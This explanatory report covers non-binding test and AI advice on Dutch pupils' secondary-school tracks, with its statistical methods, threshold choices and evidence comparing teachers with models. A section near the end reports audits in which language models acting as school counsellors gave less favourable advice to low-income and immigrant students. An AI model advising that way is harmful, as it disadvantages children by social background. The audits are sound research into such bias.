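# Non-binding AI advice on a child's educational level and future schooling

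## What is being decided, and what makes advice non-binding?

Schools decide at set moments which level, course or type of schooling a pupil enters next. Software can recommend an option, and its advice is non-binding if the teacher, school or family making the decision is free to reject it. This arrangement predates current AI. For more than a decade, Dutch primary schools have considered their own judgement of each pupil alongside a standardised test whose results include a recommended type of school. Much of the evidence on non-binding advice comes from tests like this and from simple statistical models.

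A twelve-year-old girl in her last year at a Dutch primary school, for example, needs a recommended track before she can apply to any secondary school. Tracks are the levels or types of schooling in Dutch secondary education, each with its own curriculum and diploma. In January, her school thinks the theoretical branch of the vocational track would suit her. In February, she does better than expected on the national test, and her result falls on the border between that branch and the general track above it.

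The child's teacher advises first, often with colleagues. *Discriminatie bij het schooladvies* (De Winter-Koçak and Yassine, 2024) cites inspectorate figures from 2014 showing that in half of primary schools the final-year teacher, the head and the coordinator of pupil support settled the advice together, while in 16 per cent the teacher did it alone. The child's parents then choose which secondary school to apply to, and that school admits her and picks her class. Schools list the wishes of parents and pupil among the things they consider, but one parent told the researchers that parents had no influence, formal or informal.

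### The decisions, and how hard they are to reverse

Placement means assigning a pupil to a track, a school year or a course level. The choice of track is the most consequential. Promotion decisions determine whether a pupil moves up to the next school year or repeats the current one, and a pupil who repeats cannot get that year back. A course level, such as a higher or lower mathematics class, looks easier to change, but a pupil who has spent a year in the lower class has missed a year of the higher class's material. Schools and outside bodies also decide on special support, which can give or deny a pupil access to a type of schooling. In the Netherlands, a regional partnership of schools, not the primary school, decides whether a pupil may enter practical education, the most hands-on form of secondary schooling.

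Pupils can in principle change track later, but most do not. Van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen (2025), in *Teacher bias or measurement error?*, cite an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of Dutch pupils have not changed track four years into secondary school. The government's explanatory memorandum to its 2020 reform bill, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2020), gives a matching figure of 30 per cent who move up or down in the lower years. It adds that the level at which a pupil enters still strongly determines the level at which she leaves, and eventually her chances of a job. This low mobility could mean that the original advice was good, or that pupils find it hard to leave whichever track they enter.

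Some evidence supports the second reading. In *Feiten en fabels in de overgang van po naar vo*, the Dutch schools inspectorate (Inspectie van het Onderwijs, 2022) warns primary schools that moving down is easier than moving up. At some secondary schools, a pupil in a mixed vocational and general class needs an average mark of 8 out of 10 to continue in the general track, while a pupil who started in a general class needs only a 6. The Dutch also select early. According to the memorandum, most other countries select at 14 to 16.

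### From pupil data to outcome

Advice on placement sits in the middle of a longer chain:

pupil data → prediction → recommendation → human decision → placement → outcome

The data may be test answers, marks, or a teacher's notes on concentration and motivation. A prediction uses them to estimate something nobody has yet observed, such as a pupil's chance of finishing a given track. A recommendation also names a suitable placement, which requires someone to set cutoffs. Until 2023, the Dutch test was scored from 501 to 550. A score of 540 to 544 led to a recommendation for either of the two highest tracks, and 545 or more to the highest alone, although a pupil with 544 differs very little from one with 545.

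Where to draw such lines depends partly on which seems worse, advising a lower level than the pupil could complete (under-recommendation) or a higher level than she can complete (over-recommendation). Most results on the current Dutch tests cover two adjacent levels. SLO's *Handreiking schooladvisering*, the national curriculum institute's guide for primary schools, explains these broad categories as a way to give pupils as many chances as possible. That is a policy preference, applied after the measuring is done.

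A design has a human in the loop if a person must act before the system's output takes effect. If that person decides differently from the recommendation, the decision is an override. Both terms describe only the procedure, so a teacher who signs every recommendation without reading it is still in the loop, and an override can be a good or bad decision.

The outcome is known only years later, and only for the track the pupil entered. Dutch primary schools receive data on where their former pupils are in each of the first three years of secondary school, which helps them see whether they advise too cautiously. But if the girl enters the vocational track and does well there, nobody learns whether she would have finished the general one.

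### The Dutch system in outline

Secondary education has three main tracks. Vwo takes six years and gives access to university, havo takes five and prepares pupils for higher professional education, and vmbo takes four and leads to vocational college. Vmbo has two mostly practical branches (basis and kader) and two more theoretical ones (gemengd and theoretisch), which official documents shorten to "gt" or "gl-tl". Practical education is separate from these tracks and has its own admission procedure. In recent years, 48 to 49 per cent of pupils have ended up with advice for havo, vwo or the combination of the two, according to *Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2024-2025* (Vreeken, van Aarsen and van Eck, 2026), the government education agency's monitoring study.

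The calendar since the 2023–24 school year is tight:

- Between 10 and 31 January the primary school gives its preliminary advice, for one level or for two adjacent ones.
- In late January or February the pupil sits the transition test (*doorstroomtoets*) in language and arithmetic.
- By 15 March the school has the result, which falls into one of six categories, from practical education/vmbo-basis up to vwo.
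- By 24 March the school issues its final advice.
- In the last week of March pupils apply to secondary schools.

Under the previous calendar, pupils applied to schools before sitting the test in April or May. About 16,000 a year then received higher advice after the test, and some 2,000 of them did not get into a matching school or level, often because the places had gone, which left the new advice of little use whatever its legal status. According to the memorandum, pupils whose advice was raised were seven times as likely to miss out as those who had received the right advice at the start.

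Schools currently choose among six approved tests. The government plans a single national test from 2029–30, although the responsible state secretary left room to change her mind (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *In 2030 één landelijke doorstroomtoets voor groep 8*). The test is compulsory, but four primary schools let parents decide whether their children took it in 2025. Two school boards argued in court that pupils who wrote their names on the paper and handed it in had taken the test. The Raad van State, the highest administrative court, rejected that argument in December 2026 (Raad van State, 2026, *Staatssecretaris mocht schoolbesturen met spoed verplichten om doorstroomtoets af te nemen*). A Dutch school must therefore obtain a test result, even if it may have grounds to set that result aside.

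### Four strengths of advice

"Non-binding" covers several quite different arrangements. It helps to sort advice by what the person who receives it has to do.

| Strength | What the person who decides must do | Dutch example |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Nothing; the output names no placement | A pupil's scores on the school's regular progress tests |
| Recommendation that may be ignored | Nothing, though the output does name a placement | A primary school's suggestion to the secondary school about which first-year class would fit |
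| Presumptive advice | Follow it, or give a reason for not doing so | A transition test result above the school's preliminary advice |
| Binding result | Follow it | The school's final advice, as a minimum level for the secondary school |

The suggestion in the second row is called the *plaatsingsadvies*, or placement advice. A primary school might use it to say that a pupil with advice for vmbo-gt/havo would do best in a pure havo class. The inspectorate states that the secondary school may consider this advice but does not have to, and that nobody can derive rights from it.

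The force of presumptive advice depends on what happens if nobody objects and on what counts as an objection. From 2014 to 2023, a test result above the school's advice obliged the school to reconsider, but it could then leave the advice unchanged. The first version of the reform bill, the Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van een aantal onderwijswetten* (2020), kept that duty and required the school to give reasons if it departed from the test result. Parliament went further and made upward revision the norm unless it would go against the pupil's interest. The school still issues the advice in both versions, but the default has changed, and the share of eligible pupils whose advice schools raised went from under 30 per cent to more than 70. De Winter-Koçak and Yassine noted in early 2024 that the law set no conditions for when a higher level is against a pupil's interest, so a school has considerable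 room to argue against raising its advice.

The presumption also applies only when a pupil scores above the preliminary advice. If the girl had scored below hers, the school could not have lowered the advice.

### Binding on whom?

Advice can be non-binding for one party and binding for the next. The girl's test result does not bind her primary school, which can refuse to raise its advice if it gives reasons. But once the primary school has issued its final advice, the secondary school must admit her on that basis. It may not demand another test or ask the primary school to change its advice, and it must put her in a class that includes at least the advised level. SLO gives the example of a pupil with havo advice, whom the secondary school may place in a vmbo-t/havo, havo or havo/vwo class.

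The final advice is therefore a minimum. Van Huizen and colleagues write that secondary schools as a rule cannot place pupils above the recommended level, which would make it a maximum. But the inspectorate, which supervises the schools, says they must place pupils at least at the advised level, and its reading is the safer one. In practice, the advice may still act as a maximum, because schools are allowed to place pupils higher but don't have to.

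A pupil with double advice has a right to a class only at the lower of the two levels. With vmbo-t/havo advice, for example, the pupil is entitled to a vmbo-t class but not a havo one, so part of the decision passes from the primary school to the secondary school. This affects more pupils than before. Over three years, havo/vwo advice rose from 12 to 16 per cent of pupils and vmbo-gt/havo advice from 11 to 15 per cent, according to Statistics Netherlands figures in Dagblad010's *Leerlingen groep 8 krijgen vaker hoger schooladvies* (2026).

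The advice hardly binds parents who want a lower level for their child, since they can have it if they give the secondary school their explicit consent. It does bind parents who want a higher level, because they have no matching claim. They can talk to the primary school or complain, but the memorandum cites a 2018 ruling that closed the route of objection and appeal under administrative law. The reform did give parents a right to an explanation of the procedure, as the act, in the Staatsblad (2022), obliges schools to actively inform parents and pupils about how they arrive at the advice.

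People may also treat advice as binding when it formally is not. Many secondary schools publish placement guides that list the characteristics they expect of pupils at each level. These guides never bind a primary school, but the inspectorate came across the belief that they do, and traced it to secondary schools that present them very firmly. A teacher might likewise believe that an AI system's score is binding, and her legal right to reject it is of little use if she does not know she has it.

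### Where the advice comes from

Three kinds of system can make the recommendation. One is a test-based rule, such as the Dutch transition test. The pupil answers questions, software computes a score, and fixed cut-offs turn the score into a level. The same score on the same test always gives the same recommendation, but outsiders can't necessarily see how the rule works. When the six tests replaced the old scale, de Winter-Koçak and Yassine could find no public information on how each one converted scores into levels.

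A statistical model uses the records of earlier pupils to find which combinations of marks, absences or background characteristics went together with finishing a track or dropping out. It then estimates the probability of such an outcome for a new pupil. It can use far more data than a test, but its estimates also reflect whatever shaped the earlier pupils' school careers, including the placements their schools chose for them. Someone still has to decide what probability is high enough for a recommendation.

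Language models, the systems behind current chatbots, produce a recommendation as text from whatever material a user supplies. That material can include a teacher's written remarks about motivation and independence, which the transition test leaves out but primary schools report weighing almost as heavily as attainment. A teacher who doubts a test result can ask how far the pupil was from the cut-off, but a language model may not have a fixed one. Two differently worded requests about the same child may also produce different levels. The model will give reasons when asked, but they may not describe how it arrived at the answer.

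## How does a system recommend a level, and does it predict better than a teacher?

Before a statistical model can advise on a pupil, its developers must decide what it should predict, which facts about the pupil it may use, how to weigh them, and how likely success must be before it recommends the higher track. Statistical methods can largely determine the weights, but the other choices depend partly on what the developers want from a school system.

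### From school records to a probability

Schools want to know whether a pupil could complete a given track. No record shows this directly, so developers predict a related outcome that is recorded, such as the track pupils entered, their track four years later, or their exam marks. Helbling, Tomasik and Moser (2022), in *Putting an Explanatory Understanding into a Predictive Perspective*, predicted which of three tracks pupils in the Swiss canton of Zurich would enter at about age twelve. Klapproth (2015), in *Do Algorithms Homogenize Students’ Achievements in Secondary School Better Than Teachers’ Tracking Decisions?*, built models to reproduce the decisions of Luxembourg's placement councils, made up of primary teachers, secondary teachers and inspectors. These models estimate the probability that a council would choose the academic track for a pupil.

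The inputs differ just as widely. Klapproth used each pupil's mark and standardised test score in German, French and mathematics. The Zurich researchers also had an intelligence test, the parents' education, the number of books at home, gender, home language, the teacher's ratings of behaviour, and the children's motivation at school entry. They had measured motivation by using puppets to interview the children.

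Multinomial regression is a common way to turn such inputs into probabilities. Coveney, Kapoor and Webbink (2025), in *Can Teachers and Machines Predict the Long-Run Academic Performance of Young Children?*, chose it for a Dutch comparison of teachers and algorithms. For each track k, the model computes a score from the pupil's data x:

score_k = a_k + b_k1·x_1 + b_k2·x_2 + …

It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

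P(track k) = exp(score_k) / (sum of exp(score) over all tracks)

If a pupil's scores for the vocational, general and academic tracks are 0, 1 and 1.5, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 4.48, and the probabilities are 12, 33 and 55 per cent.

To fit the model, software searches for the weights b that give the highest probability to the tracks earlier pupils actually entered. With dozens of inputs, some weights will fit the accidents of one group of pupils, and the model will then do worse on the next group. A penalty on large weights limits this. The version Coveney and colleagues use, called the elastic net, minimises

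−(average log-probability of the tracks pupils entered) + λ × [α × Σ|b| + (1 − α)/2 × Σb²]

Penalizing the sum of absolute weights pushes the weights of uninformative inputs to exactly zero. Penalizing the sum of squares shrinks large weights and spreads weight across overlapping inputs, such as language and reading scores. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. Researchers choose these values by cross-validation, which means fitting the model with different values on some pupils and keeping the values that give the best predictions for the rest.

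With only two tracks, the method reduces to logistic regression, and Klapproth published the weights for Luxembourg. After every input is rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the score for the academic track is −2.54, plus 2.12 times the German mark, 2.45 times the French mark, 0.85 times the mathematics mark, and 1.12, 1.03 and 1.40 times the test scores in the same three subjects. A pupil who is average on all six inputs has a 7 per cent probability of academic placement. The probability rises to 43 per cent for a pupil who is a quarter of a standard deviation above average on each input, and to 87 per cent for one who is half a standard deviation above. Small differences in the middle of the range therefore change the probability considerably, and a French mark counts almost three times as much as a mathematics mark.

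### From a probability to advice

Suppose a model estimates that the girl on the border between two Dutch tracks has a probability p of finishing the higher one if she enters it. Advising the higher track turns out wrong with probability 1 − p, at a cost c_high. Advising the lower track turns out wrong with probability p, at a cost c_low. The higher track has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × c_high < p × c_low, which is the same as p > c_high / (c_high + c_low)

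For a pupil with a 40 per cent chance, the advice depends entirely on the costs:

| Costs assumed | Threshold | Expected cost of advising higher | Expected cost of advising lower | Advice at p = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors cost 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Lower track |
| Too low costs 3, too high costs 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.20 | Higher track |
| Too high costs 3, too low costs 1 | 0.75 | 1.80 | 0.40 | Lower track |

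Two schools could run identical software, agree that a pupil has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in a higher track, and still give her opposite advice because they set different thresholds. Some consequences of placing a pupil in the wrong track are easy to measure. De Ree, Oosterveen and Webbink (2023), in *The quality of school track assignment decisions by teachers*, put the cost of the extra school year for a pupil who finishes one track and then moves up to the next at roughly €10,000, and add that such pupils start work a year later. It is much harder to put a figure on the discouragement of a child who fails in a track that was too difficult, but any threshold implies one. If the software shows a teacher only the name of a track, the teacher sees neither the pupil's predicted chance nor the value judgement that turned it into advice.

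With more than two tracks, the size of an error also matters. Coveney and colleagues list three ways to count an error: as 1 whatever its size, as the number of levels it is off, or as that number squared. Suppose a pupil has a 45 per cent probability of the upper vocational track, 30 per cent of havo and 25 per cent of vwo. If every error counts as 1, the best advice is vocational, the most probable track. Under the other two methods, the best advice is havo, because vocational advice would be two levels off for the quarter of such pupils who reach vwo. All three methods treat advice that is too high as just as bad as advice that is too low.

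Developers can also shift the threshold indirectly, by changing the training data. Only 13 per cent of the Zurich sample entered the academic track, and models tend to miss rare outcomes, so Helbling and colleagues added artificial pupils resembling the academic ones before fitting. This standard technique has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for academic advice. Their model, using only data from school entry, predicted the academic track for 352 pupils, of whom 161 entered it. The 191 wrong predictions might be reasonable to accept if fewer able children are overlooked, but accepting them is still a choice about which errors to prefer.

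### Outcomes that nobody observes

The threshold rule assumes that if 100 pupils with a predicted 40 per cent chance of finishing the higher track all entered it, about 40 would finish. School records cannot confirm this, because they show each pupil's results only in the track that pupil attended. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on algorithms that support human decisions, describes the same difficulty wherever a decision affects the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate a related problem, which researchers call selective labels. If a judge keeps a defendant in custody, nobody learns whether he would have come back for his trial.

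An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Of 100 pupils with identical marks and test scores, teachers sent 60 to the general track, where 48 finished, and the other 40 to the vocational track. A model fitted to the general-track records would estimate the chance of finishing at 48 out of 60, or 80 per cent, for all 100. But the teachers knew things the records leave out, such as who could work independently, and may have chosen the 60 for that reason. The true figure for the whole group could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if none of the other 40 would have finished the general track, to 88 per cent, if all of them would have. If advising too high and advising too low count as equally bad, a figure of 48 per cent leads to vocational advice and one of 88 per cent to general advice.

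*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this situation, in which the human decision-maker had more information than the algorithm. For certain loss functions, it derives a range of possible answers. Getting a single answer also requires assuming that, among pupils with the same recorded data, placement is unrelated to how they would have done, and that every kind of pupil had some chance of either placement. Neither assumption fits school tracking well, because teachers deliberately consider motivation and very few pupils with the lowest scores start in the most academic track.

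The data used to test a model also don't show how a pupil would have done on another track. If a model recommends the general track for a pupil whom the school sent to the vocational one, the test counts this as an error, even though the pupil might have done well. Teachers have an advantage in such tests, because their advice helped decide the placement that researchers check it against. Feron, Schils and ter Weel (2015) found in *Does the teacher beat the test?* that Dutch teachers' assessments weighed about twice as heavily as test scores in a pupil's first placement, and also predicted the third-year track better. Teachers may see something that tests miss, but their assessments would also predict the later track better if pupils stayed where their teacher put them.

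### Advice that brings about its own outcome

De Ree and colleagues separated these explanations for some pupils. They used records of Dutch children who took the final primary school test between 2015 and 2017, when a high score obliged the school to reconsider its advice. Pupils just below and just above a cut-off had similar backgrounds and the same initial advice, but those just above it more often started in the higher track. Chance therefore partly decided who started there, much as random assignment would in an experiment. The researchers then looked at where the pupils were four years later.

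Of the pupils who started in a higher track because they had passed a cut-off, between 50 and 90 per cent, depending on the tracks involved, were still in the higher track after four years but would have been in the lower one had they started there. The researchers call these pupils "trapped in track". The rest were in the lower track after four years regardless of where they started. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) uses the same rule to study which pupils benefit from higher advice. These estimates apply to pupils near the cut-offs, and a pupil far below one might fare quite differently.

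Four years later, a trapped pupil is still in the track her school recommended, whether that was the lower or the higher one. A researcher who checks advice against later enrolment would therefore mark either recommendation as correct, so this measure of accuracy cannot show which was better for her. If she started in the lower track, her enrolment record would also look the same as that of a pupil who could never have managed the higher one.

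Statisticians call a prediction performative when it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) distinguishes self-fulfilling forecasts from self-negating ones, such as a warning of heavy traffic that sends drivers elsewhere. Schools can produce both kinds. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes American districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and direct help to those with low chances. If the help works, such a student graduates and the prediction looks wrong, although the system did what the district wanted.

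*Performative Prediction* recounts an old argument about economic forecasts, which holds that it is possible in principle to find a prediction that matches the outcome it causes. This doesn't help much with placement advice, because a trapped pupil has two such predictions, one for each track, and only one of them leads to the higher diploma. The problem can also grow with use. If schools follow a model's advice for several years, the resulting school careers become data for its next version. If the model advised some pupils too low, those records would seem to prove it right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) warns of a similar danger in medicine.

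Advice can fulfil itself through teachers' expectations as well as through placement. *Onderzoeken wat we niet zien*, a literature review by Soeterik, Fikrat-Wevers and colleagues for the Dutch education ministry, cites research in which low teacher expectations reduced pupils' motivation, their academic confidence and the quality of the teaching they received. A low prediction could have this effect years before any placement decision if a teacher saw it and asked less of the child.

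### How often are teachers wrong?

Coveney and colleagues have the largest set of teacher forecasts, more than 250,000 predictions about Dutch pupils from a study that ran from 1994 to 2005. The study covered 600 schools and deliberately included extra schools with many disadvantaged pupils. Teachers predicted which of four tracks a child would enter, and were wrong for 65 per cent of six-year-olds, 55 per cent of eight-year-olds, 45 per cent of ten-year-olds and 20 per cent of twelve-year-olds.

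The forecasts for six-year-olds were only a little better than picking one of four tracks at random, which would be wrong 75 per cent of the time. For twelve-year-olds, the teacher predicted four out of five placements correctly, but these were a few months away and depended heavily on the school's own recommendation. That accuracy may reflect how closely schools followed the recommendation more than whether it suited the pupils.

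Most early errors were too pessimistic. Among pupils who reached a higher track, teachers had underestimated 60 per cent at age six and 15 per cent at age twelve. Overestimation stayed at around 10 per cent throughout. The errors also differed by social background:

| Teachers' error | Pupils | Age 6 | Age 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimated | Native Dutch, higher social background | 55% | 10% |
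| Underestimated | Native Dutch, lower social background, and migrants | 75% | 20% |
| Overestimated | Native Dutch, higher social background | 19% | 10% |
| Overestimated | Native Dutch, lower social background, and migrants | 10% | 5% |

Coveney and colleagues call this a systematic bias. It matters to the pupils affected, but such error rates alone don't prove prejudice. If fewer children in one group reach the higher tracks, those who do will more often have begun with weak early results. A forecaster who knew those results but nothing about the families would also underestimate a larger share of these children.

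Teachers do not underestimate pupils everywhere. In England, they generally predict higher exam grades than pupils go on to achieve, and higher ones for girls than for boys at every level of achievement, according to ADR UK's *Gender gaps in teacher grades for university admissions*. FFT Education Datalab (2025) found that teachers predicted at least a grade 4, a standard pass, in 78 per cent of entries for the exams English pupils take at sixteen, and that 74 per cent of results reached it. These close averages do not show that individual predictions were accurate, because, as FFT points out, the averages could match perfectly without any pupil getting the predicted grade.

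### Models beside teachers

Coveney and colleagues plan to run their penalised regression on the same Dutch pupils, with and without test scores, and to test whether teacher and model together predict better than either alone. In their December 2025 slides, every cell for the model's results is still blank. The other relevant studies each measure something different.

In Zurich, Helbling and colleagues predicted pupils' school tracks using random forests, which combine the predictions of several hundred decision trees. For 1,885 pupils, the model predicted 64 per cent of tracks correctly from data collected at school entry, 71 per cent when data from the third school year were added, and 79 per cent when data from the sixth were added. Always predicting the most common track would have been correct for 48 per cent. Most mistakes were between neighbouring tracks, and even the model using only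 school-entry data put only 4 per cent of future academic-track pupils in the lowest track.

That 64 per cent is not directly comparable with the 35 per cent that Dutch teachers of six-year-olds got right, because the Zurich model had three options instead of four, and the pupils, countries and selection rules were different. The researchers collected no forecasts from teachers. They did give the model teachers' ratings of behaviour and, in the later versions, school marks, so some of its accuracy came from teachers. Even with everything known at the end of primary school, the model got about one pupil in five wrong. Helbling and colleagues think the placements may involve a good deal of randomness that no model could predict.

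Klapproth compared models directly with teachers, on 2,825 pupils in Luxembourg, but looked at which produced more homogeneous tracks. One model used the weights given above and another gave all six inputs equal weight. Among pupils with very high or very low results, teachers and models did not differ significantly. Among average pupils, the models separated the tracks more sharply than teachers did. The test scores of the two tracks overlapped by 46 per cent under the councils' decisions, 37 per cent under the weighted model and 33 per cent under the model with equal weights.

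Klapproth attributes the formula's advantage to consistency. A council may give more weight to French for one pupil and to mathematics for the next, while a formula uses the same weights for every pupil. The advantage agrees with a long line of research, including a review Klapproth cites in which formulas did better than human judgement in all nine educational comparisons. But consistency removes only random error, so if the inputs are biased, a formula applies that bias to everyone.

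Homogeneity is also a poor test of good placement. The models sorted pupils by marks and test scores, and Klapproth then measured success by how similar those same marks and scores were within each track. A council that sent a hard-working pupil with middling marks to the academic track would score worse on this measure, even if she later graduated. The study did not follow pupils into secondary school. The weighted model placed 43 per cent of pupils in the academic track, close to the councils' 44, while the equal-weight model placed 55 per cent there. More than 300 children would have changed track depending on which model was used, though both produced more homogeneous tracks than the teachers did. Klapproth takes no position on whether schools should want homogeneous classes.

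Exam results are a fairer target because the teacher who makes the forecast does not decide them. In England, pupils apply to university with grades their teachers predict, months before they sit their A levels, the exams at the end of school. *Grade expectations* (2022) used the records of 238,898 pupils to predict A-level grades from results at age sixteen. The models got all of a pupil's best three grades right in 26 to 27 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for teachers in earlier research. For high achievers who had already taken the same subjects at sixteen, the models were right in about one in three cases. A random forest did no better than ordinary regression, which suggests that the information in past results limits how accurate any method can be.

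The comparison probably flatters the models somewhat. Teachers in England sometimes predict a grade for the pupil to aim at, and according to *Predicting A-level grades accurately 'near-impossible task'* (Vinter, 2020), 75 per cent of applicants received predictions that were too high. The comparison counts an encouraging prediction as an error, even if it helped the pupil. But teachers also had recent classwork and mock exams, which the models lacked. Gill Wyness, one of the researchers, told Vinter that computers should not replace teachers' predictions, and that the research showed how hard the teachers' task was.

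*Computer or teacher* (Eegdeman, Cornelisz and colleagues, 2022) reports a small Dutch experiment comparing how well teachers and algorithms predicted first-year dropout. Nine teachers on a vocational sports programme in Amsterdam and the algorithms assessed the same 95 new students. The algorithms were trained on four previous year groups and used earlier marks, intake tests and questionnaires. At the start, the teachers did better, mainly because they identified some very high-risk students whom the algorithms missed. Ten weeks later, with the first marks and absences in the data, the algorithms did better. Averaging the teachers' forecasts with the best algorithm's identified more of the eventual dropouts than either did alone, but the share of flagged students who actually dropped out was no higher.

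This fits the expectation that teachers add most when there are few records and that models improve as records accumulate. But only 24 students dropped out, and fewer teachers took part in the second round, so a different class might have given a different result. By age twelve, a Dutch pupil has six years of test scores, which should favour a model. No study here has tested whether a model would predict more accurately than the pupil's teacher which track the pupil could complete.

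### Is the social gap in advice teacher bias?

One argument for algorithms is that they might remove teachers' prejudice. In the Netherlands, children from poorer and less educated families are advised to attend lower levels than other children with the same test scores. This gap worried policymakers and contributed to the reform that gave the test more weight. Van Huizen and colleagues examined how much of the gap could come from the test itself, using data on 148,019 pupils in 3,295 primary schools.

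A test score is an imperfect measure of ability, because pupils make lucky guesses or have bad days. Suppose that one group of pupils averages 110 and another averages 100, and that 80 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences in ability. The best estimate of a pupil's ability is then 0.8 times her score plus 0.2 times her group's average. For two pupils who both score 110, the estimate is 110 in the first group and 108 in the second, because a 110 in the second group is more likely to include some luck. A teacher who has known both children for years may notice this difference in ability and base her advice on it. A comparison of pupils with equal scores will then show a gap in advice between the groups, even if the teacher ignored the pupils' families.

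Van Huizen and colleagues corrected for measurement error in the test scores in three ways, partly by using the pupils' results on other tests to estimate how reliable the scores were. Measurement error explained 35 to 43 per cent of the gap. The rest could be prejudice, or it could reflect things like motivation and classroom behaviour, which schools are allowed to consider and which may differ with home circumstances. The correction applies only to averages, so it gives a teacher no reason to mark down a particular child because her parents are poor.

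Studies generally count a pupil as under-recommended if the advice is lower than her test result. Soeterik and colleagues object that if a child has had weaker teaching or lower expectations for years, her score may already understate what she could do, and advice that matches it will look fair. They also found that Dutch research mostly records which groups receive low advice and rarely investigates why.

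A model can also put children from poorer or less educated families at a disadvantage. If its developers include parental education, as Coveney and colleagues plan to, it may well predict a lower track for a child of less educated parents than for a classmate with the same scores, because past records show that pattern. Including parental education might even make the predictions slightly more accurate. Leaving out family background does not remove the problem. The main models in *Grade expectations* used only earlier exam results, yet the share of high achievers they underestimated by two grades or more was 12 percentage points higher in ordinary state schools than in selective and private schools. The difference came mostly from poorer pupils, whose results changed more between sixteen and eighteen. Teachers make a similar error, so part of what looks like prejudice may come from the difficulty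 of predicting these pupils' results.

### Language models as advisers

A language model can give advice about a child without being fitted to records of past pupils, so a teacher can use one that nobody has tested for this purpose. Most research on such advice tests for bias by changing the pupil's described background and keeping everything else the same.

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) carried out the most extensive audit, *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*. They told six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini and Grok, to act as an experienced school counsellor, and gave them 900 short descriptions of American students. Each description appeared in 15 versions, one about "a student" and the others about, for example, a low-income student or a Hispanic male student. The models answered 243,000 questions about topics such as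 course placement and plans after graduation, each on a four-point scale.

Social class had the most consistent effect. In advice on plans after graduation based only on the label, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the unlabelled student and affluent students 0.39 points above. The models also steered affluent students towards advanced classes more often. The results for race were less uniform. Asian students tended to receive more favourable ratings than the unlabelled student. So did African American girls in advice on college, contrary to the usual findings about human counsellors. Students from immigrant families did worse when the models assessed them for gifted programmes.

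The size of the shift depended heavily on what other information the model had. The average shift was 0.19 points in either direction with vague descriptions, such as a remark that a student works hard, and 0.07 with concrete figures for marks and attendance. The effect of social class fell from 0.31 points with only a label to 0.08 with average marks and attendance. A shift of 0.08 could mean that eight students in a hundred move by one step on the scale, which would matter mostly to those near a boundary. A teacher who wants advice from such a model would do well to give it marks and test scores and leave out the family's income.

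The models also differed. GPT-5.2 showed a significant average effect for only one of the 14 labels, working-class students. Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between rich and poor, and DeepSeek's reasoning model remained biased even when it had concrete figures. A school cannot assume that such results still hold after an update. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites comparisons of student selection in which the size and direction of the bias changed between versions of a model, and concludes that each version needs its own audit. It also cites evidence that a name suggesting a person belongs to a minority can change the advice on its own.

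University advice shows similar patterns. Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, collected over 25,000 recommendations from three small open models for 360 invented applicants who differed in gender, nationality and economic status. The models favoured institutions in richer countries and often suggested programmes that matched gender stereotypes.

These audits have limits as a guide to school placement. Adamczyk and colleagues used American examples and allowed only a single letter as an answer, so the models could not explain their answers or ask for more information, as they could in a conversation with a teacher. The students in both audits are invented, so no one can check the advice against how they later did in school. A model could treat every group alike and still recommend the wrong track for many children.

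## Does placement improve when teachers may refuse a test-based recommendation?

In the Netherlands, a pupil's result on the computer-marked national test can be grounds for raising the teacher's advice but not for lowering it, and the teacher may refuse to raise it. Schools have used this system since 2014–15. For years before that, the test result determined where a pupil went, according to *Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2023-2024*, a report by the government's education agency.

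The test is a fixed scoring rule, not a learned AI model, so its accuracy tells us little about how accurate a chatbot or a model trained on school records would be. The procedure around the test is more relevant, because a school could use an AI recommendation in the same way. The teacher commits to a judgement before seeing the result, the result can change the advice in only one direction, and the teacher can refuse the change. But teachers know what a language and arithmetic test measures, and they might treat advice from a less familiar system quite differently.

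Revising advice only upwards raises it on average, because lucky test scores change the advice and unlucky ones don't. Suppose that teachers have advised the right level for 100 pupils, and that luck on the day puts 15 of them a level too high on the test and 15 a level too low. A school that always followed the test would give wrong advice to all 30, while a school that followed it only upwards would advise 15 pupils too high and none too low. The upward-only rule protects children from a bad day, but it cannot correct a teacher who advised too high in the first place.

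### One point on the test

Teachers decide whose advice to raise, so a comparison of pupils with and without raised advice would mostly reflect which pupils teachers believed in. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, by Andrea Ichino, Fabrizia Mealli and Javier Viviens, avoids this problem as de Ree and colleagues do, by comparing pupils on either side of a cut-off score. In 2015 and 2016, a pupil with vmbo-gt advice needed a score of at least 533 to become eligible for higher advice.

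The data cover almost 250,000 pupils who entered secondary school in those two years. Of these, 52,219 already had advice for vwo, the highest track, which left 197,527 who could in principle move up. About 42 per cent of them scored high enough to be eligible. The comparison uses only about 27,700 pupils, those who scored exactly at their cut-off or one point below it. The researchers checked nine characteristics, including gender, household income and the mother's education, and found the two groups well matched. They also adjusted for how strictly each school advised, since pupils with the same advice are abler at stricter schools.

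The researchers then followed the pupils for six or seven years and recorded who graduated from a higher track than the teacher had first advised. If a pupil was still at school when the data ended, the researchers assumed the pupil would earn a diploma in the current track.

Teachers often refused the test-based recommendation. They raised the advice of only 3.5 to 19.5 per cent of pupils who scored at the cut-off, depending on the year and the original advice. They also raised it for 0.3 to 2.4 per cent of pupils who scored one point below the cut-off, where the test gave no reason for a change.

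All these pupils had taken the test, so the comparison shows the effect of a score opening the advice to revision, not of a teacher seeing a score for the first time. Ichino and colleagues believe that scores also improve teachers' advice more generally, but say that finding out would take a controlled experiment.

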